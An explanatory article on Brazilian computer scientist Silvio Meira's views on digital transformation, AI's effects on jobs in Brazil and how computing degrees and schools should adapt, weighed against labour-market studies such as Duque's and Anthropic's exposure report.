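# Silvio Meira's views on AI, work and education in Brazil

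## Silvio Meira's career and view of digital change

Silvio Romero de Lemos Meira (born 1955) is a Brazilian computer scientist and entrepreneur. He is professor emeritus at the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE) in Recife, in northeastern Brazil. He also helped found CESAR, a private non-profit innovation centre in Recife that solves technical problems for companies, and Porto Digital, a technology park in the city's historic centre.

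Much of Meira's recent writing and speaking is about artificial intelligence. Losada and Gazzi (2026), in *Silvio Meira prevê fim dos aplicativos na era da IA*, report his view that technology will redesign professions, companies and the way people reach services. Meira also has an older complaint that Brazil never trained its teachers to prepare pupils for a working life in digital services. He made it to Carreira in 2021, in *Qual o papel do líder na transformação digital da sua empresa?*, an interview for the business school Fundação Dom Cabral. Both claims rest on distinctions he drew before today's AI systems existed.

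### Career and interests

Meira grew up in several towns in Brazil's Northeast because his father's employer moved the family about every three years. In 1973 he encountered his first computer, an IBM 1130 with 16 kilobytes of memory, at the Aeronautics Institute of Technology (ITA), an engineering school in the state of São Paulo. In Pesquisa FAPESP's *Silvio Meira* (2021), an interview in the magazine of São Paulo's research foundation, he calls the discovery of programming "love at first sight" and says it is why he did not pursue a career in engineering. He earned his engineering degree in 1977, a master's at UFPE in 1981 and a doctorate at the University of Kent in England in 1985. His supervisor at Kent was David Turner, a leading researcher in functional programming, a style in which programmers compose programs from mathematical functions. When Meira returned to Brazil, the national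 research council sent him a card welcoming him as the country's 49th doctor of computer science.

UFPE had four doctors of computer science when Meira and two colleagues set out to have 20 by the year 2000. The department grew, but about 60% of its computing graduates left the state to find work. In response, Meira and others founded CESAR in 1996 to bring hard problems to Recife, and companies with them. The university, CESAR, business associations and the city and state governments jointly created Porto Digital in 2000.

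Garcia, Almeida and colleagues give the fullest account of Meira's career in *A Construção do Futuro Digital em uma Trajetória de Inovação e Impacto*, a 2025 tribute. They write that he designed and constructed Brazil's digital future "brick by brick". Three of the four authors work in the UFPE department that Meira helped to build, so the tribute is more useful for dates than for judging the results of his work.

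As of September 2026, according to Losada and Gazzi, Meira chairs the board of Porto Digital, sits on the board of CESAR and is chief scientist of TDS Company, a consultancy he co-founded. He has also sat on the boards of the software firm CI&T, the retailer Magazine Luiza (Magalu), the builder MRV and the security firm Tempest, according to the profile printed with Carreira's interview. A 2020 biography from Enap, Brazil's national school of public administration, also lists CAPES, the federal agency that oversees graduate education.

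These posts let Meira see inside many companies and give him a stake in what he says about them. TDS sells help with the change that he tells companies they cannot avoid. In one chapter of *23 Anotações* (2023), a magazine made with the newspaper Valor Econômico and the telecoms company Embratel, Meira writes that a business that is neither a platform nor part of a platform's ecosystem has already ceased to exist or soon will. He then recommends strateegia, a planning tool, and discloses that he belongs to the company that provides it. His example of a successful platform is Magalu, whose board he had joined. The magazine's closing pages advertise TDS's consulting packages and short courses. In *strateegia and the phygital world*, Meira and Neves explain that their texts feed tools that TDS's trainers use.

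Meira also has a stake in education, since he has taught at CESAR School, the college that CESAR set up. These interests don't make him wrong, and he is open about TDS. But when he tells Carreira that leaders who keep acquiring new skills will be "eternally necessary", he is describing a market for his own consultancy, and the claim needs support from people with no commercial interest in it.

### Digitising and transforming

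Meira told Pesquisa FAPESP in 2021 that digitising an existing process means adding "a digital cover" to it, whereas transforming it means first asking whether it suits a digital market and rebuilding it if it does not. Rebuilding normally means creating a lot from scratch.

His example is an engine. A manufacturer that fills its plant with robots and software, but still builds the engine, sells it and loses track of it once it leaves the factory, has only digitised. If the engine keeps communicating with the factory after the sale, and the factory handles maintenance remotely, the manufacturer can learn how each engine is wearing. It also has a reason to keep dealing with the owner, and can charge for maintenance as well as for the engine. The product has become partly a service. Meira considers this the real meaning of "industry 4.0", and complains that many Brazilian businesspeople apply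 the label to factories that have merely bought more automation.

In *23 Anotações*, Meira describes how handset makers and telephone companies dominated mobile telephony until Google and Apple, neither of which had made phones before, turned the phone into a programmable service and took over the centre of the market. He thinks the reason they could do it was almost certainly that they had no legacy to defend. Meira told Carreira that retailers who thought they had leapt ahead by opening an online shop during the pandemic had only reached 1994, the year he gives for Amazon's arrival. He also warned that real transformation shifts power within a company, so in many businesses the people who carry it out do not survive it.

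The distinction is useful, though Meira relies on it rather heavily. He writes that digitalisation is "almost never" the basis of a real strategic transformation, and he supports this with examples rather than statistics. Even if he is right, digitising may still be valuable. In the Pesquisa FAPESP interview, Meira praises Brazilian farming for its gains in performance, citing family farms that went from picking cotton by hand to using modern harvesters, which looks a lot like an old job done by a better machine. Similarly, a hospital that moves its paper records onto computers may save its nurses many hours without transforming anything.

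Digitising work leaves the list of tasks roughly the same and changes who or what does them, whereas transforming it changes the list. For example, a manufacturer that once ignored its engines after selling them now needs someone to monitor them. Something similar applies to teaching. *the phygital world*, an undated English text from the strateegia project, gives "online classrooms" as an example of a change that many people in education wrongly take to be enough.

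### Figital

"Figital" is Meira's spelling of "phygital", a blend of physical and digital, to which he adds a social dimension. In the text he wrote in December 2022 and reissued as a magazine in March 2023, he describes a world in which a digital dimension extends the physical one and a social dimension orchestrates the two, almost in real time. He counts 2006 as its year zero, the year he says cloud computing and smartphones arrived. Together they let a small firm with little capital reach a potential market of billions.

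Physical things remain in Meira's view of digital change. As he pointed out to Carreira, nobody can download a cheese bread. But he holds that even a bar on a remote beach, whose owner considers it wholly analogue, now owes much of its existence to networked exchanges. For example, a customer might find the bar on a phone, pay with the phone, and post a picture that brings the next customer.

In April 2026 he tried to turn the idea into mathematics. *The Unified Field Theory of Phygital Space* (Meira, 2026) treats the cost of moving between the three dimensions as a distance that depends on direction. F(x, v) is the cost of moving from a point x in the direction v, and it need not equal F(x, −v). The total cost of going from A to B, which is F added up along the path, can therefore differ from the cost of coming back. For example, photographing a sculpture is easier than printing a solid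 copy from a digital model, and listing a product online is easier than delivering it to a distant village. Trust is a further cost, and a technically flawless platform can fail without it. The scheme treats AI agents as entities with a digital and a social presence but no body.

Meira calls this a research programme rather than a finished theory, which seems right. It assumes that costs differ by direction, and from this it follows almost immediately that distances do too, so the geometry organises an observation more than it explains one. The simpler idea that physical, digital and social life now form one space does not depend on the geometry.

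### A "hopeful realist"

Meira calls himself a hopeful realist, a term he borrows from the writer Ariano Suassuna, who came from the same state, Paraíba. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that a hopeful realist understands a problem and fights to solve it when that is possible. In the same interview he said that people should approach technological development critically, "with all its philosophical and regulatory dimensions", because the same programming skill can be used to hold personal data to ransom or to look for cancer in an image of a lung, and only the user's ethical education and values make the difference. He wanted governments to regulate Facebook because, he argued, it intervenes editorially in what people see and doesn't simply carry messages like a telephone wire. He also wanted proper funding for large research projects in the human sciences.

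Less than two years later, Meira sounded different on AI. In December 2022 he compared regulating the "preliminary and experimental" AI of the day to regulating electricity in 1752, when Benjamin Franklin was testing it with kites. He argued that regulation would need a kind of systemic thinking that nobody had or would have soon. The two positions are just about compatible, because Facebook was a mature business with familiar harms while ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and because he insisted in the same chapter that demand for responsible AI had to grow.

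Meira's comparison with 1752 depends on AI being immature, so it no longer applies once AI has matured. *Se IA escreve código, por que estudar Ciência da Computação?* (Meira, 2026), from November 2026, opens with a figure for how much of programmers' work AI already covers, which puts AI past the stage of the kite experiment. Whatever Meira now thinks about regulation, the comparison doesn't show how he views current systems.

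Dates need this sort of care throughout, because he publishes a great deal, in opinion columns for the Recife newspaper Diario de Pernambuco, e-books and papers through TDS, academic preprints, books, and a blog that was already running in 2006. The size of his output is uncertain, since Pesquisa FAPESP credits him with 54 scientific articles and Garcia and colleagues with more than 300. The engine, the "hopeful realist" and the call for philosophical scrutiny all come from 2021, before ChatGPT. *23 Anotações* is dated 2023, but Meira wrote it in the last weeks of 2022, with access to a version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3. The mathematical paper and the Diario de Pernambuco pieces are from 2026.

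### Tasks, occupations and exposure

The figure in the November 2026 column comes from a chart that the AI company Anthropic published in March of that year. Among the occupations examined, programmers had the highest observed coverage by AI, at 75% of their tasks. Meira writes that one could almost hear the verdict that the computer science degree was finished, which he rejects outright.

The figure and the answer can both be right, as a few definitions make clear. A task is one piece of work, such as writing a test for a program. An occupation is the set of tasks that make up a job. Exposure is either the share of those tasks that AI could do or the share that people already use it for. These shares can differ widely, and the chart concerns actual use. Substitution means that AI does a task in a person's place, while augmentation means that it helps a person do the task better or faster.

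For example, an employer might have ten people in the same job, which consists of ten tasks that each take four hours of a 40-hour week. If AI can do six of the tasks, the job's exposure is 60%. Six of the ten jobs would disappear if the employer handed over all six tasks completely, nobody had to check the results, fewer people could share the remaining tasks, and customers wanted no more output than before. Each person would then have 16 hours of work left, for a total of 160 hours, which four people could do.

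Under slightly looser conditions, AI might take over three of the six tasks, with a person spending an hour checking each (3 hours), and halve the time needed for the other three (6 hours). The four untouched tasks would still take 16 hours. Each of the old jobs would then need 25 hours instead of 40, so the old output would take 250 hours a week, or a little over six people. If the work also became cheaper and customers wanted 60% more of it, the total would return to 400 hours and all ten people would stay. Exposure is 60% in all three cases, but the number of jobs lost goes from six to about four to none.

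Counting exposed tasks can also understate job losses. If the six exposed tasks fill 32 of the 40 hours, complete substitution leaves work for two people, not four. Transformation in Meira's sense makes the calculation invalid, since an employer who redesigns the business may drop all the tasks or add an eleventh that was not listed. A figure like 75% indicates where change is likely. The number of people who keep the job depends on how much checking the work needs, how demand responds and how employers regroup the remaining tasks.

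## What AI does to jobs and skills

Meira gave two accounts of AI and employment in 2024 that don't obviously agree. In *Inteligência Artificial e suas Implicações Econômicas*, he and Primo Braga repeat a forecast that Brazil would lose 2.6 million more jobs than it gained between 2023 and 2027. In an interview with Brazil Journal, a business news site, he urged companies not to use AI to replace people. The article put his view more strongly, as the claim that people can't be replaced.

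### The paper with Primo Braga

Carlos Primo Braga, an economist and former World Bank director, teaches at Fundação Dom Cabral. He and Meira wrote the paper for the school, probably in the second half of 2024, since its latest references date from August of that year. They review other people's research and make no estimates of their own.

The economists Meira and Primo Braga cite disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. The optimists start from the estimate that mental work accounts for about 60% of the value that modern economies add. If AI made the people who do this work 30% more productive over ten years, the whole economy would become 18% more productive (0.6 × 0.3). Daron Acemoglu, a sceptic, expects AI to raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by only 0.66% over ten years. The two figures measure different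 things, and the 30% in the first is an assumption, but the gap is still very large. Meira and Primo Braga don't choose between them. They also cite a study in which customer service agents, especially the less skilled ones, got more done with a language model.

Meira and Primo Braga cite a World Economic Forum forecast that 83 million jobs would disappear worldwide between 2023 and 2027 and 69 million would appear, a net loss of 14 million. They attribute this to a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" centred on AI and big data. But the study they cite for Brazil, which Fundação Dom Cabral produced with the Forum and which has the same two totals in its title, lists the environmental agenda as a cause alongside new technologies, so AI accounts for an unknown part of the net loss.

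The Brazilian figure of 2.6 million has the same problem. Meira and Primo Braga first write that digitalisation and automation contribute significantly to the loss, and later that the loss is due to them. The first wording is safer. Brazil's loss would also be nearly a fifth of the worldwide net loss, a large share for one country, and they don't explain why it is so high. Fundação Dom Cabral's *Relatório sobre o Futuro do Trabalho* (2025) has a more recent forecast, covering 2025 to 2030.

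Meira and Primo Braga also cite International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that about 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI, and up to 60% in rich countries. In *FMI alerta para ‘tsunami da inteligência artificial’ sobre 40% dos empregos*, Ernesto Neves (2026) reports that the IMF was still using the 40% figure in October 2026. For Brazil, Meira and Primo Braga cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that digital technologies could affect more than 20% of jobs, with manufacturing, retail and administrative services especially vulnerable.

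A World Bank study found that generative AI could influence between 26% and 38% of jobs in Latin America, according to O Mundo Diplomático's *Inteligência artificial generativa pode impactar quase 40% dos empregos* (2024). The technology could make 8% to 14% of jobs more productive, while only 2% to 5% were at risk of full automation.

Meira and Primo Braga list several ways AI could affect inequality. David Autor thinks AI could let many more workers do tasks that an intellectual elite now monopolises, which would help the middle class. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest employment could grow at the top and bottom of the skill range and shrink in the middle. Meira and Primo Braga themselves expect AI to favour technology companies and highly skilled workers.

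Consultoria Legislativa (2026), the research service of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, reads the literature differently and concludes that the most qualified workers may be among the worst hit, because AI lowers the qualifications that some tasks require. This effect comes from the same mechanism Autor describes. If AI lets nurses do part of doctors' work, nurses gain, but doctors become less scarce.

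Meira and Primo Braga expect new jobs in software and data analysis in Brazil, but doubt that there will be enough of them or that most workers could get them. The federal AI plan sets aside R$1.15 billion of its R$23 billion, about 5%, for training, and they call its retraining measures unproven. They ask for strong social protection and help for people changing careers.

### An extension of intelligence

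The interview dates from early 2024, by Meira's count about 400 days after the launch of ChatGPT. Brazil Journal summarizes his position as being that AI is an extension of intelligence, not a tool, "and that means people can't be replaced". Meira himself calls AI "a new dimension of intelligence", alongside individual and group intelligence.

Meira thinks AI could replace people, but he argues that this is the wrong use of the technology. He expected that an AI equivalent to a contemporary Plato, able to produce a theory on request, would arrive about 1,200 days after ChatGPT appeared (around March 2026). He also said that if companies treat AI as a simple replacement, "the CEO himself may be replaced at some point".

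The article's conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because AI can extend everyone's abilities while a company needs fewer people. Suppose 100 people at a call centre each handle 50 enquiries a day, and AI then helps each of them handle 500. No machine has taken over a whole job, and everyone who stays can do more than before. But if customers still send 5,000 enquiries a day, the centre needs only ten people. If enquiries triple, it needs 30. All 100 keep their jobs only if enquiries rise to 50,000.

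More generally, if output per worker rises by a factor of p and demand by a factor of d, employment changes by a factor of d/p. Demand depends partly on price. Suppose labour is the only cost, competition passes the whole saving on to customers, and demand has a constant price elasticity ε, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. The price then falls to 1/p of its old level, demand rises by a factor of p^ε, and employment changes by p^ε/p, or p^(ε − 1). With p = 10, the 100 jobs become about 32 if ε is 0.5, stay at 100 if ε is 1, and become about 316 if ε is 1.5.

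Meira told Brazil Journal that a company that gets each employee to do the work of ten should look for a market ten times as large and keep its staff. This is the break-even condition, d = p, where demand grows by the same factor as productivity. He suggests the extra demand might come from using AI to learn so much about customers that a company could treat each one as a separate market and design services for that person alone. His example of a company that rebuilt itself properly is Magalu, which he says became 50 times larger after it began its digital transformation in 2011.

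This may be good advice for a single company, but it works less well as a forecast for an economy. A retailer can multiply its sales by taking customers from other retailers, but retailers can't all do so at once unless people buy much more in total. Some services, such as legal advice for people who have never been able to afford any, could plausibly grow tenfold if they became cheap enough. Call centres seem unlikely to grow that much, because a customer with one wrong bill has only one reason to call.

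Meira also argues that a company that fires its call-centre agents must hire IT staff to run the AI. That is true, but it may need far fewer IT staff than agents, and they will rarely be the people it fired. He also cites Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy that a court then made the airline honour. If, as Meira thinks, AI will always make errors, companies have a reason to keep people who can catch them. How many they need depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much each mistake costs.

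Meira's claim is defensible if it means that companies that use AI only to cut staff will lose to companies that use it to grow. This is compatible with the job losses described in the paper, because many companies may only cut staff, and those that use AI to grow may put their rivals out of business.

### Which skills gain and lose value

Meira used to be much blunter about replacement. In *Reescrevendo humanos em software*, a series of three blog posts, Meira (2012) predicted that software would take over human functions "within the next decades" if people had no innate vocation for them, if they were dangerous, or if they made no use of higher mental functions. He named drivers, cashiers, coal miners and electronics assemblers. He also included astronauts, because exploring space is cheaper and safer without people, and neurosurgeons, because robots are more precise. He advised readers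 with simple jobs to start learning things beyond the reach of software, and not to count on retiring before it replaced them.

In 2012 Meira imagined sleeping in a driverless car all the way to the small town of Taperoá. By 2024 he was telling Brazil Journal that drivers in New Delhi or on the outskirts of Recife are "extremely difficult to replace", because their surroundings keep changing and are hard to encode. Drivers are easier to replace on German streets, where signs are uniform. He had moved from his 2012 rule, which ranked jobs mainly by how much thought they need, towards ranking them by how predictable their setting is. The change was sensible, because the World Bank study found that women and urban, younger, more skilled and formally employed workers are at greater risk of automation from generative AI, which is nearly the reverse of what the 2012 rule would predict.

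Meira's article "O Futuro do Trabalho e o Trabalho do Futuro" ("The Future of Work and the Work of the Future") came between the two. It appeared no later than 2023, when Fundação Dom Cabral linked to it from an infographic about collaboration between people and AI. The infographic quotes Meira as saying, without singling out any skill, that people will need to reinvent their skills, careers and agency throughout their lives.

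The infographic also includes a list of skills, which comes from the World Economic Forum rather than Meira. On that list, physical, manual and basic cognitive skills lose value. Technical skills such as data analysis and robotics gain value, as do critical thinking, decision-making, creativity, and social and emotional skills such as empathy and adaptability.

In 2012, Meira advised people to learn to do what software can't yet do. This has become harder because software improves while they learn, and he forecast that it would soon be writing theories. His advice also assumes that beginners can get a first job in which to learn.

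### Young workers in Brazil

The best Brazilian evidence on that assumption comes from Daniel Duque's *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, a study for the blog of FGV IBRE, an economic research institute. Duque starts from earlier work by Paulo Peruchetti, Fernando de Holanda Barbosa Filho and Janaína Feijó, who used an International Labour Organization (ILO) index that scores occupations by what generative AI could do with their tasks. In the third quarter of 2025, almost 30 million Brazilians, 29.6% of workers, were in occupations with some exposure, including about 5.2 million in the most exposed group. Exposure was higher among women, young people, the better educated and workers in the Southeast. The blog's summary describes all 30 million as affected by AI, but Duque cautions that potential exposure isn't the same as impact.

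He looked for actual effects in Brazil's quarterly household survey, PNAD Contínua, from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. He studied whether people had a job and the logarithm of their real earnings. Simply comparing exposed and unexposed occupations would be misleading. If a young clerk lost an office job to AI and became a delivery rider, the survey would count that person in a less exposed occupation, and the loss would not show up in the exposed group.

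Duque therefore froze exposure in the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT. Using people aged 14 and over, he estimated the probability that someone with a given age, sex, education, race, state, and urban or rural home worked in a highly exposed occupation. This probability, E, is a person's predicted exposure. He then estimated, separately for ages 18–29, 30–44 and 45–59, an equation of the form

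Y = α + Σ β_τ (E × quarter τ) + controls + error,

where Y is the outcome and β_τ measures how much more it has changed since the base quarter for people with higher predicted exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β for employment is −0.10, and that one group has a predicted exposure of 0.5 and another 0.2. The first group's chance of having a job has then fallen by three percentage points relative to the second's. The controls absorb anything that hit a whole state's urban or rural areas in a given quarter. Finally, Duque subtracted the trend that already existed before AI.

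Among people aged 18 to 29, the coefficients for employment and earnings turn negative after generative AI arrives and become more negative through 2024 and 2025. For the two older groups, both stay close to zero, although earnings decline somewhat in the most recent quarters. Duque plots the size of the falls in charts but gives no percentages in the text, so his study supports a claim about direction and age group, but not a headline figure for jobs lost.

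He asks for caution because the ILO index measures potential rather than adoption and the period is short. Another reason for caution is that the data contain at most three full quarters before ChatGPT, which is very few for estimating a trend and projecting it 11 quarters ahead. Any error in the quarterly slope is 11 times as large by the end. Predicted exposure also depends heavily on education, and the controls don't let the effect of education change over time. If demand for young graduates weakened after 2022 for some other reason, the method would attribute part of the fall to AI.

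Other evidence suggests that AI has not caused a general collapse in employment, and Duque doesn't claim that it has. According to Jornal de Brasília's *IA não provoca 'queda generalizada' do emprego, afirma OCDE* (2026), the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found no general fall in employment from AI and unemployment close to a record low. PwC's *Barômetro de Empregos de IA 2026* (2026) reports that Brazilian job advertisements fell in 2025 for most levels of exposure to AI, but not for the most exposed quarter of occupations, which had about 2.7 advertisements for every one in 2021. This is some evidence against the idea that AI is destroying demand for exposed work. It doesn't refute Duque, because the total number of advertisements for an occupation can hold steady while employers ask for more experience.

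Duque's explanation is that AI, or senior staff using it, takes over the standard tasks that juniors used to start on. This could be true even though studies often find that AI helps less experienced workers most. A junior agent who already has a job may benefit while the employer hires fewer new ones. Meira's rule not to fire anyone doesn't address this, because a company can follow it and still shrink by not replacing people who leave.

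### Rodgers's objection

In *Ficção, pistas falsas e realidade* (2024), Gerry Rodgers, a former director of the ILO's research institute in Geneva, calls the hype about AI a red herring and argues that the future of work depends much more on social institutions than on technology. Neither Duque nor Rodgers mentions Meira.

Rodgers looks back at old predictions. A forecast from 1950 was that automation would cause a depression far worse than that of the 1930s within 25 years. A book from 1973 opened with the fear that machines would do almost all human work within 40 years. John Maynard Keynes expected a 15-hour week by 2030. Rodgers argues that higher productivity didn't end work because demand grew and absorbed the extra output. This is the best historical support for Meira's answer about finding more market, although Rodgers has a very different outlook.

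But Rodgers adds that the results for workers varied widely. In the decades after the Second World War, industrialised countries had strong unions and governments that managed demand, and new technology came with plenty of good jobs. From the 1980s those institutions weakened, and technological change came with insecure work. He expects AI's effects to vary too, since it could help an architect explore more options or help a company disguise its employees as independent contractors. The outcome depends on who makes the decisions, and he wants workers to have more power over them.

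Meira's example is his own region, the Northeast, where only a third of employment is protected wage work and almost 60% is informal. He mentions the Jeep factory in Pernambuco as an island of formal jobs in a sea of informality. More recent figures are consistent with this. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Desigualdades marcam a formalização do trabalho entre jovens no Brasil* (2026), fewer than half of Brazilians aged 16 to 19 who work have a formal contract, and young people in the North and Northeast rely more on informal odd jobs. They had trouble finding a decent first job long before ChatGPT.

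Rodgers writes that AI only classifies and associates data and can't reproduce human analysis or creativity, which is no longer a fair description. His argument that institutions matter more would hold even for a very capable technology, but his conclusion that AI is therefore a distraction is less convincing. If good jobs are scarce in the Northeast, losing some of them matters more there, and the World Bank found that automation threatens formal, urban and skilled workers most. Someone who loses an office job in Recife may find only informal work.

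Duque reaches policy conclusions close to Rodgers's. He recommends retraining in short modules, certificates for skills, protection for people between jobs, and rules that let workers contest automated decisions. He agrees with Rodgers that much of the outcome will depend on institutions. Meira and Primo Braga also ask for social protection. But in the interview, Meira was speaking to company leaders, and his appeal to them not to fire people does nothing for the majority of workers in the Northeast, who have no formal employer.

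## What Brazilian schools and universities should teach

If AI takes over the tasks beginners used to start with, students have reason to ask what they should learn. In his column of 9 November 2026, Meira asks why anyone should study computer science if AI writes code, and denies that the degree is finished. Whether he is right depends partly on what Anthropic's 75% figure for programmers measures, and partly on whether universities teach the work that remains once code takes little effort to produce.

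### What the 75% measures

The figure comes from *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report that Anthropic published on 5 March 2026. The report introduces a measure called observed exposure, which combines an estimate of what language models could do in theory with data on what people use Claude, Anthropic's own model, for. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), automated and work-related uses count for more than other uses.

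For example, a job might consist of four tasks that each take a quarter of the week. Workers fully automate the first task with AI and get some help from it with the second. AI could speed up the third, but nobody uses it for that, and it can't help with the fourth. The job's theoretical exposure is therefore 75%. If full automation counts as 1 and partial help as 0.5 (weights invented for this example), its observed exposure is (1 + 0.5)/4, or 37.5%.

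The 75% figure means that programmers already use AI across most of their work, not that AI writes three-quarters of all code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* gives the exact figure as 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry specialists at 67.1%.

A computer science degree also leads to jobs other than programming. The Decoder reports that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks across all computer and mathematical work, but people were using them for only 33%. Since programmers are well above 33%, some other jobs in the group must be below it. US statistics count programmers separately from software developers, who do more of the design. This helps Meira's case, although the gap between 33% and 94% may close as people adopt better models.

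Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but they found weaker hiring of young workers. They also compared their coverage scores with official US employment projections. Each additional ten percentage points of coverage goes with 0.6 points less projected growth by 2034, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. At that rate, an occupation with 74.5% coverage would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with none. The same projections show the number of programmers falling by only 6%, but they start from 2024, when AI coding tools were much weaker.

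### More code, not much more software

A better test of Meira's claim is what happens to software when code becomes easy to write. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to records of their AI use. They compared three generations of tools. The cumulative increase in commits (saved changes to the code) was 40% with autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; 140% with interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and 180% with autonomous agents, which work alone.

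The gains were smaller for finished products. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. Each release therefore took more than twice as many commits as before (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2). The gap was even wider for interactive agents alone, which IT Brew reports led to 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to review) and 20% more releases.

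Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified formula makes the consequence clear. Let A be the work that AI speeds up, H the work that people still do, and output

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If A, H and output all start at 1, raising A to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output to only 1.24. Even unlimited A would raise it to no more than 1.26. With A at 2.8, doubling H would raise output to about 2.27. The equal weights are an assumption, so the predicted 24% gain is close to the observed 30% partly by luck. But with other weights too, nearly all further gains come from the human side once code is plentiful.

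This is good evidence that computing skill keeps its value when AI writes code, because somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fit it into a larger system. But these tasks remain a bottleneck only as long as people do them better than AI, and autonomous agents are improving at them too. Demirer and colleagues also didn't test whether a degree teaches these skills, which developers may well learn at work.

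They also found that across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise. People have limited time for apps, so software could have improved without usage rising. Still, the finding suggests that a software company can't count on finding a much larger market, which is awkward for Meira because he told companies in 2024 to look for one. Employers could need fewer graduates even if the degree remains worthwhile.

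### What belongs in a computing degree

Claudia Motta and Leila Ribeiro, who have both held education posts at the Brazilian Computer Society (SBC), also defend computing education, but they are more critical of its present form. In *Habilidades e competências meta-computacionais* (2026), they expect AI to automate coding on a large scale. They warn of high unemployment among professionals who can't adapt, and of students abandoning courses that remain purely technical. In their view, curricula are extremely rigid, lag behind the technology and neglect its social and ethical side, partly because lecturers lack preparation.

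They want universities to teach what they call meta-computational skills, the ability to understand and improve one's own thinking while working with AI. The list includes critical thinking, creativity and adaptability, which could come from almost any report on the future of work. Their argument is better than most because they tie nearly every item to technical knowledge. Students need to understand the limits of computation to judge what to automate, and they need the fundamentals to adapt to new tools, because the tools don't last. They compare a creative programmer to a painter, who has to know paints, canvases and brushes.

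Suppose a student asks AI for a program that merges two lists of hospital patients, and the program works on ten test cases. Those successes are inductive evidence, but they don't show what happens when two patients share a name and date of birth. To find out, the student has to reason deductively from what the program does. Someone who has never learned how such programs work may not think of the question.

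This is probably the strongest reason to think the degree isn't finished. But the fundamentals are now harder to teach, because students have traditionally learned them by writing small programs, and AI now writes those programs for them. A university that keeps its old homework may produce graduates with good marks and little of the knowledge that Motta and Ribeiro consider essential. It could instead ask students to find faults in AI-written code or explain their own code in person, but both take more of the lecturers' time. Motta and Ribeiro call for continuous training of lecturers and revised curricula, but they offer no data on how graduates of a reformed course would fare.

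### The lecture and the teacher

Meira mostly criticizes how schools teach. In Bett Blog's August 2023 interview, *The lecture-style class is dead for the vast majority of students*, he said that "education today is the bureaucracy of learning". He took students' low engagement as a sign that they had lost interest in repetitive classes that only convey content and give them nothing to do. Bett runs trade fairs for education technology, so his audience had products to sell.

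Meira wants to replace the lecture with a figital classroom, in which students learn together in person, have online material available and connect with other people. He draws on John Dewey, the American philosopher who argued for learning through experience in *Experience and Education* (1938), and adds his own scheme of individual, group and artificial intelligence. AI would analyse the behaviour of a class, or of thousands of students at once, to work out each student's level. Students who were ahead could explore new topics, while teachers concentrated on those who were struggling. He considered merely asking ChatGPT questions a misuse of both human and artificial intelligence.

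The proposal addresses a real problem. A teacher with five classes of 40 has 200 students, and spending ten minutes a week on each student's difficulties would take more than 33 hours. Software that could do even part of this diagnosis would be valuable. But if it placed 90% of students correctly, it would still misplace 20 of the 200, and somebody would have to catch those errors, because a student wrongly placed at a low level might spend months on work that is too easy. The software would also need a lot of data about children.

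Meira's case against lectures goes further than his evidence supports. Bored students may be learning little, but engaged students aren't necessarily learning more. Low engagement can also have causes other than lectures, such as poor reading or an unsafe school, and both are common in Brazilian schools. A pupil who can't yet read a maths problem may benefit more from a teacher's clear explanation than from freedom to explore.

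Some computing lecturers share his dislike of the lecture. In a paper from a November 2024 seminar, Alex Bastos, Viviane Santos and Samuel Moreira propose peer instruction, which the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur developed in 1991 (in Ribeiro and Duran, 2024, *I Seminário dos Grandes Desafios da Educação em Computação no Brasil*). Students read the material at home. In class, the teacher briefly presents a key point and asks a question about it. Students think, answer, discuss their answers with a partner and answer again, and the teacher then explains the solution. If too few answer correctly (fewer than 90% in Bastos and colleagues' proposal), the teacher goes over the topic again.

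Peer instruction is a smaller change than the one Meira proposes, because the teacher still explains things, but for less time. Bastos and colleagues predict fewer failures and dropouts but haven't yet measured either. They also repeat a popular claim that students who teach others learn with up to 95% effectiveness, but describe no experiment that supports it. Meira made a similar point from experience when he told Pesquisa FAPESP in 2021 that he only knows something when he can teach it to someone else.

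Meira told Bett Blog that teachers shouldn't fear AI tools, that nobody knew how to use them, and that teachers should bring in their students and learn together. He described teachers as people trained to learn new things in context and to tackle what they have never seen before, not as "living encyclopedias". He most wants students to acquire the same ability.

The advice was reasonable in 2023, when he described AI as a game that everybody was starting at level zero. It suits a professor with time to experiment better than a schoolteacher with 200 students. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2021 complaint that Brazil never trained its teachers for a digital economy. The advice assumes that teachers can learn new technology in context, but without that training, some of them will be unable to.

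### A decade without a strategy

Meira made his best-known complaint about national policy the same year. Asked what Brazil was missing, he told Pesquisa FAPESP that it was strategy, and that the country had gone through "yet another decade without it". The Portuguese version of the interview (de Pierro, 2021) appeared in January of that year, so he meant roughly the 2010s. He was talking about industry, science, technology, innovation and entrepreneurship rather than schools.

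Taken literally, the complaint is wrong, because the federal government had adopted the Brazilian Strategy for Digital Transformation in 2018. But Meira means something more demanding by strategy. He admires countries that set themselves a challenge and pursue it for decades, with the state paying universities and companies to work on it together. His examples are DARPA, the US defence research agency, which he credits with the country's electronics revolution, and NASA's US$480 million contract with SpaceX. His counterexample was 5G mobile networks, for which he said Brazil had no platform of its own and no prospect of one.

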